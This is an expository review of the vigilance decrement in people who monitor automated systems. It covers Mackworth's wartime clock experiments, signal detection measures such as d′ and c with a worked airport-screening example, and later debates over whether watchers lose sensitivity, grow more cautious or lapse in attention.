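# The vigilance decrement in people who monitor automated systems

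## What a vigilance decrement is and how it is measured

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how often people detect rare critical events, or in how quickly they respond to them, as they spend longer on watch. For example, an airport security officer might check X-ray images of ten bags a minute, with a weapon in one bag out of fifty, or about one every five minutes. The officer would show a vigilance decrement if they caught eight in ten weapons at the start of the shift but only six or seven in ten an hour later, even though the bags were no harder to read.

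Norman Mackworth first measured the vigilance decrement in the laboratory in the 1940s, after British radar observers began to miss submarines late in their patrols. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years. It matters for automation because machines tend to take over routine work and leave a person to watch for occasional failures. The US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants and patient monitoring among the fields where work has changed in this way.

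The critical signal is the rare event that the watcher must detect, here a weapon. The event rate is the number of items, critical or not, that the watcher must judge per minute, which is ten at this checkpoint. Prevalence is the share of items that are critical signals, here 2%. Time on task is how long the watcher has been working without a break.

Event rate and prevalence are easy to confuse because changing one often changes the other. If the checkpoint speeds up to twenty bags a minute while weapons still arrive every five minutes, the event rate doubles and prevalence halves to 1%. An experimenter who then found more misses would not know which change caused them. Some experimenters have therefore kept prevalence constant by increasing signals in proportion to the other items, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people still did worse at the faster rate.

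Laboratory watches are usually shorter and denser than real ones. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) showed 595 students a new character every 1.04 seconds, an event rate of about 58 per minute. Each character appeared for 40 milliseconds against a patterned background. The students had to press the space bar for a zero and do nothing for a D or a backward D. Each block of 90 characters contained 15 zeros, a prevalence of about 17%. The task took nine minutes. Among the 293 students who received no feedback on their scores, the share of zeros detected fell by about 3 percentage points from each block to the next, while mistaken presses for a D rose by less than half a point.

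In everyday speech and some of the medical literature, "vigilance" can mean wakefulness in general. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, use it only for the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. They distinguish it from arousal, the body's general readiness to react. A driver can be wide awake on an empty highway and still fail to notice brake lights ahead. They also distinguish it from sustained attention, which they define as more intense and continuous processing. In their examples, a long empty highway calls for vigilance, while city traffic at rush hour calls for sustained attention.

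### Other reasons why people miss signals

To show a vigilance decrement, a researcher has to divide the session into periods and compare performance across them. An average over the whole session hides the decline, and Hemmerich and colleagues criticize many studies for reporting only that average. Group performance usually drops steeply at first and then levels off. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. However, individual watchers often do not follow the group pattern, and some studies find no decline.

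A detection rate that is low from the first minute is a different problem from a vigilance decrement, and a rest break is unlikely to help because people performed no better when they were fresh. In the 1960s Adams and his associates had people monitor complex displays for several hours. The displays had between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could present a signal at any moment. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the decrement in these experiments as absent or minimal, yet the watchers missed a good many signals throughout. *Hacking The Human*, a study of email security, describes a prevalence effect, in which accuracy drops as signals become rarer. This effect can lower detection regardless of time on task.

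Performance can also drift over weeks or months. Someone who checks an AI system's output every day may gradually look less closely, or lose the skill needed to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, and between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, partly to counter the effects of prolonged exposure. It also warns of organizations in which nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it, a problem that a night's sleep would not fix. To detect this drift, an employer would have to compare performance in the opening minutes of a shift now with performance in the opening minutes of a shift months earlier, because comparing early and late minutes within one shift measures only the vigilance decrement. Performance can also improve from day to day. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount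 a 1961 symposium discussion about watchers who improved with practice from one day to the next.

Even within a single session, something other than time on task may slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its actions were correct. The actions came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer waits. Because long and short waits occurred throughout the session, the researchers could attribute this slowing to disengagement from the task and separate it from the effect of time on task. The sample was small, but the design shows how easily the two effects could be confused if actions became less frequent as a session went on.

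Automation complacency, unlike all of these, means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants, usually while doing other work. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A pilot who is busy with the radio and a changed route may leave the autopilot's display unread for ten minutes and miss a failure. This can happen early or late in the flight, even to an alert pilot. The officer at the X-ray screen, who has only one task and looks at every bag, can still show a vigilance decrement. Researchers who study complacency therefore compare how often the operator checks the system with how often it fails. Infrequent checks may be sensible for a system that hardly ever fails.

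### Signal detection theory

A watcher who begins to miss more signals may have become worse at telling signals from other items, or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Researchers have applied it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

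Signal detection theory assumes that every item gives the watcher some evidence that it is a signal. Weapons give more evidence than umbrellas on average, but the amount varies, and an umbrella at an odd angle may look more like a gun than a gun seen end-on. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, draw this as two overlapping bell curves along a scale of evidence, one for signals and one for everything else. The watcher sets a criterion on the scale and reports any item that exceeds it. A reported signal is a hit, an unreported signal is a miss, and a report when there was no signal is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of signals reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other items reported.

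Two numbers follow from these rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for a watcher who cannot tell signals from other items at all, and grows as the curves move apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the watcher demands before reporting. It is 0 at the neutral point, where the two curves cross, and higher when the watcher is more cautious.

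The improvement with practice discussed at the 1961 symposium shows how the two numbers work. Watchers had made more hits and fewer false alarms from one day to the next, and a participant supposed that their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed and, according to Klein and Feltmate, explained why at the blackboard. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves move apart, which means d′ has increased.

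### A worked example

Suppose that early in the shift the checkpoint officer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and c is about 0.40. Later the hit rate falls to 65%. The meaning of this drop depends on how the false-alarm rate has changed, if at all. The table shows two possibilities and the results of each for 1,000 bags, 20 of which hold weapons.

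| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Weapons found (of 20) | False alarms (among 980 harmless bags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 16 | 49 |
| Later, more cautious | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 | 13 | 20 |
| Later, less able | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 | 13 | 49 |

If false alarms have dropped to 2%, d′ has hardly changed. The officer can distinguish weapons from other objects about as well as before, but wants more evidence before stopping a bag. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen by almost half a unit and the officer has lost some ability to tell weapons from other objects.

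In the less able case, c also rises, from 0.40 to 0.63, even though the officer's threshold has not moved relative to the harmless bags and the false-alarm rate is therefore the same. This is because c is the threshold's distance from the neutral point, which shifts when the two curves come closer together. If c had stayed at 0.40 while d′ fell to 2.03, the hit rate would have dropped to about 73% and false alarms would have risen to about 8%.

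In both later cases the officer misses seven weapons instead of four, but the remedies differ. A supervisor can try to make a cautious officer more willing to report by changing the instructions, the penalties for each kind of error or the number of signals. Skinner and Giesbrecht note in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that researchers have shifted criteria by altering prevalence, instructions and rewards. If the criterion, c, returned to 0.40, the cautious officer would again find about 79% of weapons, with false alarms at about 5%.

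The same encouragement would work badly for the officer whose d′ has fallen to 2.03. To get back to a hit rate of 80%, that officer would have to accept a false-alarm rate of about 12%, or about 115 needless bag searches instead of the earlier 49. A clearer image, a slower belt or a rest would help more. Stanislaw and Todorov write that quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes, and that remedies designed for such a change would fail if sensitivity were falling.

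### Why the detection rate is not enough

The detection rate, or hit rate, is 65% for both of the later officers, so it cannot show which one became more cautious and which became less able. Only the false alarms distinguish them, and a study that does not record false alarms, or records too few to estimate their rate, cannot show what has declined. Some familiar summary scores have similar problems. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 75 points early in the watch, 63 for the cautious officer and 60 for the less able one, so a change in caution alone lowers this score almost as much as a loss of ability. Overall accuracy can mislead in the other direction. Because harmless bags are so common, the cautious officer judges more bags correctly than before while missing more weapons. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the related concern that two designs for AI-assisted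 decisions may lead to equal performance although one of them has shifted the user's evidence threshold.

Even when experimenters record false alarms, they may be unable to tell lost ability from increased caution, because many vigilance experiments produce almost no false alarms. For example, a watcher might at first find 80% of signals and raise a false alarm on one harmless item in 1,000, then later find 65% and raise one in 5,000. True d′ is about 3.9 both times, so only caution has increased. In a block with 75 harmless items, however, the experimenter will usually count no false alarms in either period. The z of zero is infinite, so the experimenter has to substitute another rate. Robison and colleagues replaced rates of 0 with 1%. Using 1% in both periods makes the calculated d′ drop from 3.17 to 2.71, and the watcher appears to have lost ability. Skinner and Giesbrecht call this a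 floor effect and recommend tasks that produce more false alarms.

The choice of substitute also affects d′. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two common corrections by simulation. One, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If a watcher finds all 15 signals in a block, this rule changes the hit rate from 100% to about 97%, whereas Robison and colleagues would enter 99%. That difference changes d′ by nearly half a unit, as much as the whole loss of ability in the checkpoint example.

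According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the watcher's caution only if both curves are normal and have the same spread. To test this, researchers need graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes-or-no answers. The theory also assumes that the watcher attends to every item. A daydreaming watcher reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. Researchers disagree about how much of the decrement comes from such lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 participants, found more lapses and more caution over time but no loss of sensitivity.

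Finally, some signals stay in view until somebody responds. Watchers may then detect nearly all of them, so researchers have to look for any decrement in the response times. Early researchers found that responses slowed as a watch went on. Klein and Feltmate point out that either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion should slow responses. A longer response time by itself therefore does not show which has occurred.

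## Mackworth's clock experiments

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, searching for German submarines by radar. An observer had to watch the radar screen continuously for a small blip. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, these observers had extensive training and every reason to do well, yet they missed more blips as a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why.

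The air force needed to know how long a watch should last. That same year, Mackworth and Kenneth Craik sent its Coastal Command preliminary notes on the best length of watch with the ASV Mark III airborne radar set. Craik went on to direct the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit, which opened in Cambridge in 1944, and Mackworth joined its staff. By then Craik expected the watch-keeping studies to help factories set their work periods too, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*. Mackworth published an article, *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, in 1948 and a 156-page monograph, *Researches on the measurement of human performance*, in 1950.

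### The clock task

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a much simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, jumping the same distance every second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and the participant had to press a key when this happened. The pointer moved on a second later, so a participant who had looked away could not check.

Accounts differ on how often the double jumps came. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half hour, while Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives twelve in 20 minutes. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, mentions that some intervals were very much longer than others, which may explain the difference. Both figures would be right if the twelve double jumps fell within about 20 minutes of each half hour and a long gap took up the rest.

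The clock's pointer jumped 60 times per minute, and twelve jumps per half hour were critical signals. That is about one jump in 150, or 0.7%, far below the 17% in the task that Robison and colleagues gave to students.

The participants were British military personnel, according to Noyes's short history of the field. Most of the experiments used a two-hour watch. Mackworth left each participant alone in the room because a radar operator would be alone in practice. In 1950, Fraser used the clock to study the angle of the display and did not find the usual decline. He suspected that his presence in the room was the reason. He tested the idea with a different task, in which people watched a series of circles for an occasional one of unusual size. They did much better with the experimenter in the room than when alone.

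### The size and timing of the decline

Mackworth compared the four half hours of the two-hour session and found that participants did considerably better in the first than in any of the others. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection dropped by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of the session. If this means ten percentage points, the average participant missed roughly one more double jump out of twelve in the second half hour than in the first. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which seems strong for a loss of that size, although an air force flying many patrols would miss many contacts as a result.

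The drop from a fresh start may have been larger than 10 percent. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 vigilance studies and criticized the habit of scoring performance in periods of 10 to 30 minutes. Most of the loss occurs in the first 30 minutes, so a single score for that period averages over the steepest part of the decline. Mackworth's figure for the first half hour probably includes signals that participants missed because their performance was already declining. Researchers had little choice but to use long periods when signals were rare, since they need at least two signals to calculate a percentage. Five minutes of the clock task would contain two on average.

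Teichner also found larger declines when the signal involved movement, as the double jump did, than when it was stationary. He attributed the difference to eye fatigue, but that cannot be the whole explanation because Mackworth found the same pattern in a listening test. Participants heard regular bursts of tone and had to report the rare ones that lasted longer.

A third test used a simulated radar screen, on which an echo could appear in several places and stayed visible for four seconds. Performance declined sharply when the echo was dim but hardly at all when it was bright. Similarly, in the clock task, people who missed few double jumps at the start showed little decline, while those who missed many did even worse after half an hour. When Mackworth retested people a few days later, their performance declined again, so they had recovered in the meantime but had not learned to avoid the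 decline.

When the Royal Air Force heard about these results, it had operational records to compare them with. Broadbent writes that submarine detections showed a similar rapid drop after the start of an operator's watch. He gives no figures, but this is the best evidence that the decline was not just a product of the laboratory. Unlike the clock task, the records include only the submarines that were detected, so the comparison works only if submarines were equally likely to be within range early and late in a watch.

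### What prevented the decline

In a later experiment, Mackworth had two men share the two-hour watch, each alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Detection stayed roughly constant. Broadbent concludes that whatever causes the decline must disappear quickly with rest. The arrangement in effect used only the first half hour of each man's watch, when detection was good, but it required a second trained observer.

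In another experiment, Mackworth telephoned the participants after an hour and asked them to do even better for the rest of the test. They returned to full efficiency, but the improvement faded after another half hour. Shalev adds that having to wait for the call made performance worse overall. The call was both an interruption and a request for more effort, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Klein and Feltmate group it with the rest break as an interruption, while Shalev calls the message motivating.

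Feedback had a more lasting effect. Shortly after every double jump, participants heard either "Yes, that's right" or "You missed one there" over a loudspeaker. With these messages, they kept up their performance for the full two hours, in the listening test as well as the clock task. The method depends on knowing when each signal occurs. Mackworth had scheduled the double jumps, but nobody on a real patrol could have told an observer that he had just missed a submarine.

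Mackworth also gave some participants Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, and their performance stayed level throughout the watch. Inert tablets had no effect, so the benefit came from the drug rather than from the belief of having taken one. Noyes describes the benefit as short-term.

One attempt to prevent the decline failed. Participants also watched a second display, on which a pointer representing an aircraft moved across a map. Mackworth told them to be especially alert and expect more signals when the aircraft entered a danger zone. It entered the zone after an hour, but their performance declined just as it did in people without special instructions.

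Klein and Feltmate summarize this result by saying that urging people to be attentive had no effect. That is true of the warning about the danger zone, but the telephone message also urged people to try harder, and they did better for half an hour. The timing may explain the difference. Participants received the telephone message midway through the watch, when their performance had already dropped. They received the warning beforehand and had to remember it and act on it an hour later without prompting.

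Broadbent reports all these results in words rather than percentages, so it is hard to tell which measure helped most. Later researchers measured the effects of breaks, feedback and stimulants more exactly.

### Mackworth's explanation

Mackworth explained the decline by analogy with conditioning experiments on animals. A dog that is given food after each flash of a lamp learns to salivate when the lamp flashes. If the flashes then continue without food, the dog gradually stops salivating, a process called extinction. Mackworth's participants had learned to press a key when they saw a double jump, and then sat alone for two hours with no reward for pressing it.

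The analogy accounts for several of the results. Feedback takes the place of the food, so the response does not die out. The telephone call resembles a sudden noise in the dog's laboratory, which can briefly bring back an extinguished response (disinhibition). Mackworth could explain the effect of rest using the American psychologist Clark Hull's concept of reactive inhibition, a reluctance to repeat a response. This reluctance builds up with each repetition and fades during a pause. Teichner names this concept as the main source of Mackworth's proposal.

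Broadbent accepted the resemblance but saw a problem with the simplest version of the theory. If people were losing the response to the signal itself, their performance should decline faster when signals are more frequent, since each signal would add another unrewarded response, but some experiments showed the opposite. A defender of the theory could reply that people stop responding to the ordinary jumps, which are far more numerous, and that this loss of response spreads to the double jumps because they look similar.

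That version does not easily explain the radar test, in which a brighter echo nearly abolished the decline although the watch was just as monotonous. It also does not easily explain why performance sometimes rises during a watch. Broadbent mentions signs of a warm-up at the beginning of the clock task, and Deese found signs of a spurt at the end of his own sessions. Within a decade of the 1948 article, psychologists had proposed at least three other explanations, based on expectation, stimulation and wandering attention.

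### How other researchers used the task

The clock task was easy to build and vary, and the experimenter knew exactly when each signal occurred. Teichner collected studies published between 1950 and 1971. Some used the clock itself, and others used close variants, such as lights that failed to come on in sequence or a sweeping hand that paused. The software company Millisecond still distributes 60-minute and 20-minute versions in its *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*. Many newer tasks produce a decline within minutes, and Shalev considers it an open question whether this is the same phenomenon that Mackworth observed over half an hour or more.

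Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews (1956) changed the task by giving people one key for double jumps and another for ordinary jumps, so that they had to press a key every second. Performance still declined, which shows that sitting idle was not the cause and that having to respond to every item does not guarantee that people stay vigilant.

The uneven spacing of the signals seems to have contributed to the decline. In 1956, Baker had people watch a simulated radar screen while contacts under the chair recorded how much they fidgeted. When signals came at fairly even intervals of about two minutes, people became more restless but did not miss more signals. When Baker used the irregular timing of the clock task, the results were almost the same as Mackworth's.

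How long the signal lasts may also matter. Fraser found the usual decline when each of his circles was visible for one second, but none when each was visible for more than two. In a similar experiment, Adams (1956) found that longer or brighter signals improved performance overall without significantly changing the decline. Broadbent suggests that Adams may have missed the effect because he tested different people in each condition, and people differ greatly in how much they decline.

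In his own experiment, Broadbent asked people to watch twenty dials and act when any of them gave a dangerous reading, which stayed in view until they responded. They responded as quickly at the end of the session as at the beginning. Many industrial alarms also stay on until someone responds, unlike the signals in Mackworth's clock test. In 1972, Teichner wrote that the decline was "more presumed than established" and thought that researchers had been too quick to theorize.

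### Differences from real monitoring

Mackworth's participants usually had nothing else to do, whereas pilots and process operators who monitor a system commonly have other duties. These duties can draw attention away from the display but can also break up the monotony. Mackworth's experiments addressed this only through the telephone and the map.

The clock task also involved no automation. Participants judged every jump themselves, and nothing else would detect a double jump they missed. The task therefore cannot show how often people choose to check a machine that rarely fails, or how a long run without failures affects that choice.

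Most participants in experiments of this kind had little practice. Teichner complains that researchers typically gave people a short orientation and one or two sessions, although at least two studies had found that people missed considerably fewer signals with practice. Missing a double jump also had no consequences, whereas missing a submarine could lead to the loss of a ship. However, the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay had the training and motive that laboratory participants lacked, and they also missed more as the watch went on.

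Mackworth measured performance by the number of signals that people missed. Miss rates alone cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from greater caution about reporting signals. Researchers began to apply signal detection theory, which separates the two, to vigilance only in the early 1960s.

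## Whether watchers see less, report less or stop attending

### The first conflicting results

Two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with sounds and visual signals, and concluded that the criterion became stricter during a watch while d′ stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses, and found that d′ fell. It fell even in forced-choice tests, where people must pick one of several answers and so cannot score worse just because they are reluctant to report.

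Neither result settled the question. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiments, so there was no vigilance decrement for caution to explain. Forced choice rules out caution but not inattention, since a person who was looking away has to guess and will often guess wrong. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in a review published the same year, suggesting that watchers keep deciding whether to attend to the display at all. Klein and Feltmate note that a period of inattention is hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, because both reduce hits and false alarms.

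Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds. People had to report the occasional slightly brighter flash and indicate after every flash how sure they were. Again d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory's best guess was that sensitivity declines only in tasks that require difficult adjustments of the senses. Klein and Feltmate consider this highly unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor had seen a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task, with d′ anywhere from 1 to 3, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

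In a follow-up experiment in 1965, Jane Mackworth used brighter flashes as signals and found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Three years later she compared her pausing clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping clock, and d′ fell only on the pausing clock. The misses on the jumping clock may therefore have come mostly from caution or inattention.

John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 newer studies in 1977. In these studies, the watchers' criterion consistently became stricter, which often accounted for the whole decline in hits. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%, roughly as much as for the less able officer in the checkpoint example.

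### Fast events and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies tried to work out which tasks cause a loss of sensitivity by sorting published experiments according to features such as the event rate and whether the task was simultaneous or successive. In a simultaneous task, each item contains everything needed to judge it, as when two lights flash together and the watcher reports when one is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare each item with a remembered standard, for example by reporting when both lights are dimmer than usual.

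Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity (d′) falls only when a task is successive and its event rate is high, and even then not always. Swets put the boundary at 24 events per minute. By this rule, an officer who judges ten bags a minute should lose no sensitivity.

In 1979 Parasuraman tested the rule on four groups of listeners, each for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, they heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and they had to report any that was slightly louder. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, so prevalence was the same. After every sound the listeners chose one of four confidence ratings, so Parasuraman could estimate d′ from more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

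Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but d′ declined only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate. The tasks also differed in that only the simultaneous one involved hearing a tone through noise, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights and no noise. Hits fell whether people had to notice that both lights were dimmer, that one was dimmer than the other, or that a small circle had appeared in one of them. But d′ fell only in the first of these tasks, which depended on memory.

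### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, and divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, and the mean effect was 0.71.

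See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, where the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the breakdown, which covers 136 of the 138 conditions:

| Type of task | Mean effect at a low event rate | Mean effect at a high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, simultaneous | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
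| Sensory, successive | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |
| Cognitive, simultaneous | 0.00 (1 condition) | 0.47 (30 conditions) |
| Cognitive, successive | 0.78 (3 conditions) | 0.76 (5 conditions) |

Parasuraman's rule correctly predicts that successive sensory tasks show a larger loss at a high event rate (0.72) than at a low one (0.38). But it also predicts no loss in simultaneous tasks, and the largest effect in the table, 0.91, is for simultaneous tasks at a low event rate. That figure comes from only seven conditions, but the 0.74 for simultaneous tasks at a high event rate comes from 30 and is harder to dismiss. See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in many more kinds of task than researchers had believed.

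The effect sizes do not show how many more signals people missed. Because See and colleagues divided each drop by the variation in the scores, a small but very consistent drop could produce a large effect size. In 2016 three psychologists argued that most of the studies shared an error, which combining their results could not correct.

### The objection about false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity were increases in caution, hidden by the floor effect. Modern laboratory tasks are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so only their hits can fall as they grow more cautious.

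To test this, they needed a task in which false alarms were common enough for a decline to be detectable. More than 100 online participants saw a word every 1.3 seconds and had to respond if it named a four-legged creature, such as a llama or a squirrel. Ten words in every hundred were these signals. For one group, the other 90 named ordinary objects, such as a phone. For the other group, ten of those 90 were lures, which named creatures without four legs, such as a canary or a lobster, and which people were more likely to report by mistake.

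When the researchers counted all false alarms together, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they compared only the responses to signals and lures, the increase in caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. They inferred that the loss in the first analysis was an artifact.

In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied that the lures had changed the task. They argued that with three kinds of word, a person might use one threshold to separate objects from creatures and another to separate lobsters from llamas, so no single d′ or criterion describes the performance. They also objected that nobody had checked whether an online watch, which people could complete anywhere and with others around, was equivalent to one in a laboratory.

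Fraulini and colleagues also noted, correctly, that near-zero false alarms distort measures of caution as well as sensitivity. This supports neither side, because false alarms that are too rare to measure a loss of sensitivity are also too rare to rule one out. Another of their arguments seems to weaken their case. They wrote that, according to the theory that watching uses up mental resources, the many neutral words would drain the resources needed to tell signals from lures. People should then have become worse at telling the two apart, but they did not.

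The same five researchers, who had criticized the original study, then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) reported that hits and false alarms declined and responses slowed, much as they had online. Sensitivity increased over the 12 minutes, with or without lures, while people became more cautious. The researchers advised against using the separate analysis of lures to draw general conclusions about vigilance.

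Many vigilance studies report A′, a common alternative to d′ that has a similar flaw, although researchers long regarded it as free of assumptions about the shape of the two curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell when the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity stayed constant. Calculating d′ does not always avoid the problem. Robison and colleagues, who had replaced false-alarm rates of zero with 1%, extended their task to 18 minutes. Without feedback, d′ dropped by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Their participants also became more cautious, which may account for part of the drop.

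Klein and Feltmate accept that false alarm rates near zero can create a spurious loss of sensitivity, but think Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. The title of the 2016 article by Thomson and colleagues limits its claim to "modern" vigilance tasks, which readers could easily overlook. The older experiments by Mackworth and Taylor had plenty of false alarms, so near-zero rates do not explain their result.

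### How inattention distorts d′

Inattention can look like a loss of sensitivity even when false alarms are common enough to measure. Suppose the checkpoint officer again begins with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so that d′ is 2.49. Later in the shift, the officer stops paying attention to about 19% of the bags and lets them all through. The officer judges the remaining 81% exactly as before.

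The hit rate is now 81% of 80%, or about 65%, and the false-alarm rate is 81% of 5%, or about 4%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.13 and a criterion of about 0.68, up from 0.40. The officer is just as able and no more cautious with the bags they look at, but a supervisor would conclude from these figures that the officer had become both less able and more cautious. Encouraging the officer to report more readily would do little good, because the extra misses come from bags the officer did not look at.

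In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by requiring an answer to every image. People watched a stream of images and judged whether each lasted a short time (1.64 seconds) or a long time (2.04 seconds). One image in ten lasted the longer time. The researchers could therefore tell a missing response from a judgment of "short". Missing responses became more frequent but did not account for the decline in hits. The criterion rose from one five-minute block to the next, and d′ showed no significant change. But people can press a key without thinking, so some of the "short" answers may also have come from inattention.

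### Psychometric curves

Psychometric curves can separate inattention from caution and loss of sensitivity. An ordinary vigilance experiment produces only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each period, and two numbers are too few to estimate all three. The researcher therefore varies the strength of the signal, records how often people report a signal at each strength, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results.

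Suppose that people see two dots and must report when the dots are more than 30 pixels apart. The chance of a report at separation x is

P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − μ) / σ) + L × g

The lapse rate, L, is the share of items on which the watcher is not attending. The guess rate, g, is the share of those lapses on which the watcher reports a signal anyway. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The parameter μ is the separation at which an attentive watcher reports a signal half the time, and σ measures how imprecise the watcher's judgments are. Fitting the curve means finding the values of L, g, μ and σ that best match the responses.

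The table shows what happens to a watcher who starts with μ at 30 and σ at 5 when one thing changes at a time.

| Share of items reported when the dots are: | 20 pixels apart | 30 pixels apart | 35 pixels apart | 50 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| More cautious (μ = 35) | 0% | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| Less sensitive (σ = 10) | 16% | 50% | 69% | 98% |
| Inattentive to 10% of items, never guesses "signal" | 2% | 45% | 76% | 90% |
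| Inattentive to 10% of items, guesses "signal" on 30% of those | 5% | 48% | 79% | 93% |

Greater caution moves the whole curve to the right, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses in attention lower its upper end, because an inattentive watcher misses even the most obvious signals. Guesses during lapses raise both ends. The less sensitive watcher and the inattentive one would look much alike if tested only at 35 pixels, where they report 69% and 76% of signals, but they differ clearly at 50 pixels.

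The method depends on including items that an attentive person would almost never get wrong. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* distinguishes true lapses, which persist however strong the signal is, from errors on the easiest items that the experimenter happened to use. Those errors may only mean that the items were not easy enough. The fitted lapse rate can also include effects other than inattention. According to *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, people may lean toward one answer because of what happened on previous trials. Averaging over such trials produces a curve that approaches its ends slowly, which can look like lapses when the curve is fitted.

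### What the curve studies found

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared how 99 young adults performed in the first and last four minutes of a visual vigilance task. They found evidence of greater caution, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. Because their analysis allowed for lapses, the loss of sensitivity is evidence against the view that all such losses are artifacts.

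Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. The task was to report which way an arrow pointed, but to press a different key if the arrow was slightly above or below its normal position. Klein and Feltmate report that an earlier analysis, which used A′, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity in the same data. Using the curves, Román-Caballero and colleagues attributed the change to lapses instead.

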